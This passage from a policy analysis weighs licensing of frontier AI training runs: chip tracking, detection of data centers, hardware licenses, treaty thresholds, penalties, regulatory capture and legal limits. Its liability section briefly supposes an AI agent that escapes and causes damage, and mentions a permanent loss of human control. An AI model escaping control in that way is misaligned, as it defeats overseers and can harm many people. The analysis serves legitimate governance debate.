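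The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible," but representatives of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, privately told Representative Bill Foster that they could meet them, according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December, Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defense act, which had not yet passed. Nvidia had just announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips.

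Satellites can find large data centers because of their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this method quickly loses its value for smaller clusters (see table). The table's figures are based on 1 to 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 40% utilization.

| Chips | Power | FLOP in 90 days | What is visible from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100–140 MW | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Very large cooling plant; difficult to conceal |
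| 10,000 | 10–14 MW | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Cooling towers unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1–1.4 MW | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1–0.14 MW | 3.1 × 10²³ | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need a data center large enough to detect by satellite, while one of 10²⁵ FLOP probably would not. The estimated limit for detection is about 10 megawatts, but the evidence for it is thin. In the one study that supports it, software found every data center above that size but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a developer that hid its cooling equipment could make even a larger site hard to find.

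Electricity records also can't prove that anyone is training a model. AI training draws a lot of power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. Still, a steady draw of 45 megawatts gives an inspector a good reason to visit.

### Smaller sites and lower thresholds

Developers have usually trained frontier models on tightly connected chips, because the chips exchange huge amounts of data. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer between exchanges, so a run can use several distant sites. If a developer divided 32,000 chips equally among 32 sites, each site would draw about 1.4 megawatts and look unremarkable from a satellite.

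Ansari reports that startups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The largest of these are one-fortieth the size of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, and it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. Dividing a run also doesn't reduce the number of chips the developer has to buy or rent, and every additional site needs staff, power and network connections. Distributed training therefore makes satellite imagery less effective for detection to a much greater extent than it does chip tracking.

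A falling threshold makes detection harder more generally, because smaller runs need fewer chips and less power. In the earlier example, the threshold that follows capability would fall from 10²⁶ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years. A 90-day run at that level takes about 1,200 of the same chips and 1.7 megawatts. Faster chips would further reduce the number of chips needed.

The number of places to check also grows. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If one team could inspect 50 sites a year, annual inspections of every site above 10 megawatts would take 7 to 27 teams. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 megawatts would take 200 to 600 teams, even if no data center were disguised as something else.

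### Licenses built into chips

A chip could also check for permission itself. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that handles all data going in and out. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the chip's secret keys and can permanently disable it.

A permit system could use this design as follows:

1. The authority approves a run and signs a digital license that specifies the chips, the maximum FLOP and an expiry date.
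2. The guarantee processors check the signature and allow the chips to work together as a large cluster.
3. During training, each processor attaches a signed receipt to its results, recording how much computation went into them. The processors add up the receipts as they combine the results.
4. When the total reaches the limit or the license expires, the chips stop the run or return to a basic mode that allows only small clusters.

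The limit could be the next hold point, so the developer would need a new license to continue past it. The processors could confirm that a run had stayed below its limit without revealing the exact total or the model's design.

Some of the chip features needed to detect and stop unapproved training runs already exist. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys built in at the factory, checks that its firmware is genuine, and can produce signed reports about its own state. It also counts operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, so they have little protection against an owner who wants to falsify them. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying, which shows that licensing chip features can work commercially.

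Nobody has yet built an enclosure for AI chips that could reliably keep out a determined government, or shown that the receipts work across a frontier training run. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that the security features on Nvidia's chips did not yet support work shared among several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common enough. If work began in early 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 2.4 × 10²³ by mid-2032, which 76 of today's chips could complete in 90 days. Hardware licenses would therefore arrive too late to control that capability, because developers could still use older chips without metering.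 The licenses could still be useful for larger models.

Foster plans to propose a simpler system next year, in which advanced chips would have to verify a license before operating, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This could make smuggled chips useless, but it would not stop a company from using licensed chips for an unapproved training run unless the license also depended on what the chips were doing.

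The political objections may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. A government that can withhold licenses can shut down another country's computers. A Chinese regulator has already asked Nvidia whether features like its optional location software could give the United States secret access, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to the rules could require signatures from several governments, so that no country could use the system alone.

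Ansari sorts 20 methods of hardware governance into four levels of readiness. The table gives those most relevant to training permits.

| Readiness | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Deployable now | Cloud records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections, cutting off cloud customers |
| Near-term engineering | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant operation counters, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, hardware licenses |
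| Speculative | Runs that start only after several parties approve them cryptographically |

Ansari concludes that the methods an international treaty would need most are the least developed. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about sites that inspectors already monitor, because inspectors can always have the chips switched off. The two positions are compatible. Switching off a data center also stops its approved work, whereas the less developed methods would let an authority permit one run and block another in the same building.

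### Thresholds in proposed treaties

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. Licensing or monitoring begins at the "regulated" threshold. The last column shows how many chips a 90-day run at the lowest threshold would need, under the same assumptions as before.

| Proposal, all from 2025 | Prohibited above | Regulated above | Chips at the lowest threshold |
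| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | About 3 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not specified | About 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensing) | About 3,200 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensing) | About 3,200 |

Scher and colleagues would ban runs of 10²⁵ FLOP everywhere, while Miotti and colleagues would start licensing runs at that size. Satellites could not detect a run of 10²² FLOP on three chips. Scher and colleagues instead want to move AI chips into monitored facilities and regulate clusters as small as 16 H100s. This fits their low thresholds but requires governments to control far more hardware.

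Miotti and colleagues would also prohibit clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and Aguirre would prohibit those faster than 10²⁰. If these limits refer to peak speed, the largest legal cluster under Miotti and colleagues' proposal would have about 10,000 of the example's chips and need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest under Aguirre's would need about nine and a half months. Miotti and colleagues' speed limit would therefore restrict developers long before their prohibition on total compute did.

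### Whether licensing would move training abroad

If only one country required permits, a developer could train its model elsewhere. That country would then lose investment and tax revenue, and it would gain little safety if the model trained abroad was just as dangerous.

There is some evidence that companies would move training runs abroad to avoid restrictions. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion of US export controls, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described Chinese companies renting AI chips from foreign cloud providers and using new data centers in Malaysia. He estimated that Malaysia had added about 3 gigawatts of capacity in a few years, enough for more than 60 simultaneous runs of 45 megawatts each. But these companies couldn't legally buy the best chips at home. A developer facing only a 60-day review would have much less reason to move, especially if its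 chips were already installed.

A permit law can apply to companies as well as places. The United States could require any company headquartered there to get permission for training runs abroad. A country with a large market could also ban the sale of models trained without an equivalent permit. Neither rule would stop a foreign company that had no plans to sell in that market.

Belfield would use the supply of chips to reach such companies. He proposes an international agency to check national regulations and an agreement to let only countries that meet its standards import the most advanced chips. A government that tried to attract developers by keeping its rules weak would then lose the hardware they needed. This could work as long as a few allied countries control chip production, but it would become less effective as China improved its own chips.

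The United States has already tried to control models made abroad. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that a January 2025 rule required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It also covered weights that foreign companies produced using US-controlled chips. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

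The replacement focuses on access to chips. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will give a company based in China, or in another country on a restricted list, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilization, a customer just below it could complete about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centers, so customers can't avoid it by dividing their work among them. It can also apply to chips already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

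Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, officials presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A permit system could copy this rule to make suppliers ask whether a customer has permission to train. The present rule depends mainly on the customer's nationality, so it does not cover an unapproved run by an American company in Malaysia.

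The rule also revives the question of whether remote access counts as an export. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule appears to expand the Commerce Department's authority. If Congress wanted a permit law to use the same method, it would need to settle that question.

Relocation is therefore a serious objection to licensing in a small country with little influence over chips. It is a weaker objection to licensing in the United States, especially for the largest runs. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need over 320,000 of the chips in the example and about 450 megawatts, which few countries could provide without American cooperation.

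### Stopping a run and deterring the next one

Once officials find an unapproved run in the cloud, the provider can stop it by suspending the developer's account. If the developer is using its own data center, officials would need a legal order, and might have to cut off the power if the developer ignored it. Officials would also have to secure the saved checkpoints, since the developer could otherwise resume training somewhere else.

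Penalties have to make an unapproved run a bad bet even if the authority might miss it. Suppose a company expects to gain $5 billion from such a run. If it keeps the model after being caught, the expected fine has to exceed the whole gain. If it loses the model, being caught also costs it the $5 billion:

fine needed if it keeps the model = gain ÷ chance of being caught

fine needed if it loses the model = gain × (1 − chance of being caught) ÷ chance of being caught

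| Chance of being caught | Fine needed if it keeps the model | Fine needed if it loses the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $5.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion | $45 billion |

By comparison, even the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $10 million a day for violating an emergency order would total only $900 million over 90 days. Taking away the model makes a large difference when detection is likely, but very little when it is not. It is also imperfect, because staff would remember what they had learned and someone might have kept a copy.

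Losing access to chips could be a stronger deterrent than a fine. If a company expected future training to bring in $50 billion, a 10% chance of losing its chip supply would cancel out a $5 billion gain from an unapproved run. Under the November rule, data centers that serve restricted companies without a license already risk losing future chip exports. The threat is less credible against a company whose models the government depends on.

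Fines also do little to deter a startup that has spent all its money on the run. The new firm in the earlier example, with a budget of $300 million, could not pay a fine of $5 billion. Penalizing the cloud provider for failing to check for a permit would make more sense, since the provider could afford the fine and could refuse the job. Prison sentences for executives who knowingly train without permission could also work where fines don't, because the company can't serve the sentences for them.

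A government that trains a model in secret is harder to deter. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an agreement between major powers would be stable under three conditions:

- Other countries would detect cheating soon enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at or below 75%.
- The participants believe that developing AI without coordination carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
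- They value winning at no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the existing balance of power.

In a rough calculation where the existing balance is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as complying. If slower detection raised the chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2. Inspectors would therefore have to find a secret run while there was still time to respond, which would be hardest if the country had spread its chips among many small sites.

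## Delay, market power and legal limits

Even an authority that could detect every unapproved run might do more harm than good. It could delay useful models, protect the companies already in the lead, or let a president punish a developer he disliked.

### What approval has cost in other industries

The best evidence on delay comes from drug approval, because the United States sped up reviews while still requiring approval. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Typical review times fell from roughly two years to roughly one. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs that later proved unsafe.

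Slow reviews had clearly done harm, but the study compares slow approval with faster approval, not with having no approval requirement. Thalidomide gives some idea of the harm that requiring approval can prevent. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, but in fewer than 20 known cases in the United States, where the FDA had not approved it. Review deadlines may also create safety risks. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data.

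Applying for approval can become expensive, as it has in nuclear power. The reactor company NuScale said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for review, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then took over three years to approve it. But licensing is only part of the industry's trouble. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got their license about four years after the application, but the first took another eleven years to enter service, largely because of construction problems.

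Nobody has a good estimate of how many accidents nuclear licensing prevented. Licensing may also have caused deaths by keeping coal plants running. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. An opinion article in Common Dreams plausibly claims that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer, but it gives no figures.

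Officials who approve AI training runs would probably have the same incentive to be too slow as drug regulators do. The public notices the victims of a product that regulators approved, but rarely the people who would have benefited from one they delayed. Delay may do less harm in AI, because most users of a delayed model can keep using the previous one, whereas a patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment. The exception is a model that defenders need urgently, for example to find software flaws before attackers do.

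Delay is becoming more expensive for the developer. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part is about $114 million a day. Refusing one run would not waste all of this, since the company could use the chips to serve customers, but commitments this large give a company a strong reason to fight any pause.

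### Whether licensing protects incumbents

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval systems tend to favor large, established firms because they can lobby for rules that suit them, often get faster decisions with less evidence, and can more easily afford to apply. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) predicts that licensing would be a barrier that many new companies could not overcome.

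Suppose an application costs $20 million. The new firm in the earlier example has a budget of $300 million and needs $210 million for its run, so the application would take more than a fifth of the remaining $90 million. It would take 0.4% of the $5 billion the rich lab spends on research each year. An application as expensive as NuScale's would cost more than the new firm's entire budget.

The main reply is that a high threshold exempts nearly all developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies developing frontier systems, and a startup that can't afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below a threshold set at that level. This argument is convincing today, but cheaper chips or a lower threshold would weaken it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests duties in proportion to a model's capability, free compliance software, and grants for academic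 and nonprofit developers. These measures would help, although grants wouldn't shorten the wait for a decision.

The reply also fails for licenses that are not based on compute. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress, and smaller ones to get a charter from a new authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not define "AI company." Jayapal wants to reduce concentration and would bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure behind them. But a growing startup that needed a vote in Congress would be very exposed to lobbying by its rivals.

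If licensing mainly protected the leading companies, they should be asking for it, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now proposes permits for training. Although OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government testers evaluate the most capable models without the power to approve or block them. Anthropic does want the government to be able to block models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's framework exempts smaller companies, which is evidence against that accusation.

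The companies' lobbying is better evidence that they want to influence who regulates them and how. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would leave the Commerce Department as the only federal agency able to seek a model's suspension, and would override some state laws.

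Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, is therefore a bigger worry than the cost of applying. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture can happen without corruption, and proposes private governance instead of a central regulator. But private regulators would face a similar problem. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which favors competing private regulators, concedes that two or three developers may be too few clients to keep them competitive. Having so few frontier companies makes licensing cheap for everyone else, but it also makes any regulator dependent on those companies for information and experienced staff.

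### Publishing the weights

An authority can reverse its approval of a hosted model. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could switch it off for everyone. If the company had published the weights, the authority could have fined it, ordered American websites to remove the files and told cloud providers not to run them, but it could not have deleted a copy on a private server abroad. The developer also can't see how people use those copies, so a duty to report incidents has little effect on open models, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

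Supporters of open models fear that licensing would stop developers from publishing them, which would hurt both researchers and the companies that want to run a model privately. An authority could reduce that harm by approving publication in stages. The developer would first offer the model online for perhaps six months, then publish the weights if testers still found the model acceptable after removing its safeguards.

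Requiring permission before training may be especially useful when safety depends on filtering the training data, because an authority can require such filtering only before the run. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted learning the missing material, even after further training on about 300 million tokens of it, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The models were far smaller than frontier ones, so the result may not hold for the models a permit would cover.

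A harder objection is that developers abroad, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, also publish weights. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators should ask how much danger an open model adds, given what people can already get elsewhere. By that test, an authority should be strictest with the first open model to have a dangerous ability. Refusing that model might give defenders some months to prepare, but refusing the fifth such model would achieve very little.

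### Staff, access and expertise

A permitting authority needs access to unreleased models and company records, secure computers for running dangerous tests, and people who understand frontier training. Khan notes that the US government has weapons experts and classified intelligence, but lacks model access and the newest testing methods, and has too few people who have worked at frontier companies.

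The American testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million in 2024. According to Khan, a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. The UK's AI Security Institute is better established, with a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It tests models before release, but companies give it access voluntarily, and it can't stop a launch.

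A budget of $100 million could pay for a narrow permit system. Four teams of 15 people could handle the 20 applications a year in the earlier example. At $400,000 a person, including overheads, the teams would cost $24 million. Sixty applications would need ten teams and cost $60 million. These figures are illustrative, but they support Khan's view that hiring is the main difficulty. Special hiring rules can speed up recruitment without closing the gap with industry pay.

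The authority would have to recruit from the companies it regulates, and some staff would expect to return to them. Khan therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before officials take industry jobs. Industry experts could help design tests, but the authority should publish the methods and make the final decisions. Khan also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a team of government testers may be quicker to set up and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

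Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let untested models through. Under prior approval, understaffing would instead delay safe training runs. The agency's job may also get harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that models become more difficult to oversee as they grow more powerful.

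### Limits on political misuse

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a powerful regulator could spy on companies in the name of safety, demand backdoors or retaliate against those out of favor. The Center for American Progress imagines a president blocking one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Ordinary administrative safeguards would make such abuses harder, though each can be evaded.

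| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | How an official could still cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published criteria | Inventing a standard for one company | Interpreting vague criteria unfairly |
| Deadline | Punishing a company by not answering | Repeatedly asking for more information |
| Written reasons | Hiding retaliation | Citing classified or insincere reasons |
| Quick appeal to a court | Keeping an unlawful refusal in force | Relying on judges' reluctance to question security claims |

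Anthropic suggests further limits on a power to block models. The agency could act only on specified violations, not on its own opinion of the risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. It might also have to sue rather than impose a restriction itself. Requiring a specified violation would not work for training permits, because the authority has to judge a model that nobody has tested. Equal treatment would work if the authority published enough of its decisions for outsiders to compare them.

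Preventing abuse conflicts with acting quickly. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defends requiring a court order as protection against abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi replies that the government has to be able to take a model down first and argue later, because some mistakes would be permanent. The conflict is milder for a run that has not started, because waiting for a judge prolongs the delay but creates no new danger.

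Appeals help less when a company is afraid to use them. A developer that needs another permit next year may accept an unfair condition instead of suing. A permit law could also let affected customers sue, as one of Anthropic's customers did in June. An independent commission would offer some protection, but less than such commissions once did, because in 2025 the Supreme Court allowed President Trump to remove members of several independent agencies while the members' lawsuits continued.

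### Whether a model is protected speech

If training or publishing a model counts as speech, the First Amendment limits how the government can license it. The closest rulings concern ordinary software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another held that code is speech, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a trial judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. As of December 4, 2026, there is no known appellate ruling on whether training a model or publishing its weights is protected.

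Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment protects much AI output, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib argues that AI output is not protected speech because no person is communicating through it. Alan Rozenshtein denies that there is any general right to distribute models. Training seems the easiest stage to regulate, because adjusting parameters communicates nothing. A developer could reply that banning the creation of a tool for speech also restricts speech. Publishing weights looks more like publishing source code, although people can't read weights the way they can read code.

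In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove that the film was unprotected. If judges applied this to training permits, the developer would no longer bear the burden of proof, and the regulator could not block a run for long by failing to decide. But in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require these procedures for a park permit that had nothing to do with the content of speech, though the permit still needed clear standards and court review. A training permit would have a good chance of qualifying for this more lenient treatment if it were based on security and dangerous abilities, but not if it depended on a model's political opinions.

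### What an agency can decide and what it owes an applicant

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance. After *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. An agency that based a national permit system on an old statute, such as the Defense Production Act, would therefore probably lose in court.

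Congress could solve this by passing a permit law, but it would still have to guide the agency's choices. The Supreme Court upheld a broad delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) because the statute contained an "intelligible principle." According to Wilkins, the Sanders–Casar bill gives broad power to define "advanced" AI. A court would be more likely to accept that power if Congress specified what the definition should achieve, such as covering models that could cause mass deaths.

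The Constitution also requires due process before the government takes away liberty or property, but this protects a license holder better than a first-time applicant. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a benefit counts as property only if a person has a legitimate claim to it, not just a hope of getting it. A qualified developer has a stronger claim if the law says the authority "shall" approve any run that meets fixed criteria than if it says the authority "may" approve it. Federal administrative law separately requires agencies to decide license applications within a reasonable time and give brief reasons for a refusal.

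Officials can sometimes suspend a license before holding a hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed New York to immediately suspend a horse trainer over a drug test on his horse, but required a prompt hearing afterwards. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company with wind farms near a Navy site was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. An AI authority could probably keep its test questions secret, but might have to disclose much of the rest of its case.

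### Liability, insurance and audits

Liability avoids many of these problems. A developer can start training at once but has to pay if its model causes harm. Liability also covers small models that a compute threshold misses, and the government doesn't have to judge which runs are safe. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care alongside a federal power to block models.

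Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a firm worth $5 billion plans a run with a 1.2% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $1.2 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $60 million, or 5% of the expected harm, so it has far too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap, and an insurer might demand inspections before covering a run. But insurers need data to set a price, and a catastrophe could produce more claims than the whole industry could pay. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared compensation fund of about $16 billion, and they still need licenses.

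The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a stronger form of liability in 2024. When a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Companies would then pay for near misses while they can still afford to. But the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. If an escaped agent did $20 million of damage and had a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, the risk would justify $1 billion in punitive damages, but the court's limit would usually keep them below $200 million.

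Audits can reveal bad practices before harm occurs. In September, 20 organizations asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). But an auditor without the power to act on the findings can only warn. Khan finds OpenAI's position on liability similarly incomplete. OpenAI opposes blanket protection from lawsuits but does not specify what standard of care a company must meet or who could sue.

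*Frontier AI Regulation* argues for licensing on the grounds that it prevents violations instead of punishing them later. Prevention matters most when the harm is irreversible, as some AI harms would be. A court can order compensation for a hacked server, but no payment would undo an engineered pandemic, and a permanent loss of human control might leave no survivors to compensate. Liability is therefore a poor alternative to licensing for the worst AI harms, though it is a reasonable one for most.

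Courts can also act before harm occurs. According to thezvi, eight states suing OpenAI want a court to forbid further tests of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If they succeeded, a judge would have to decide which safeguards were adequate, without a regulator's technical staff or published criteria.
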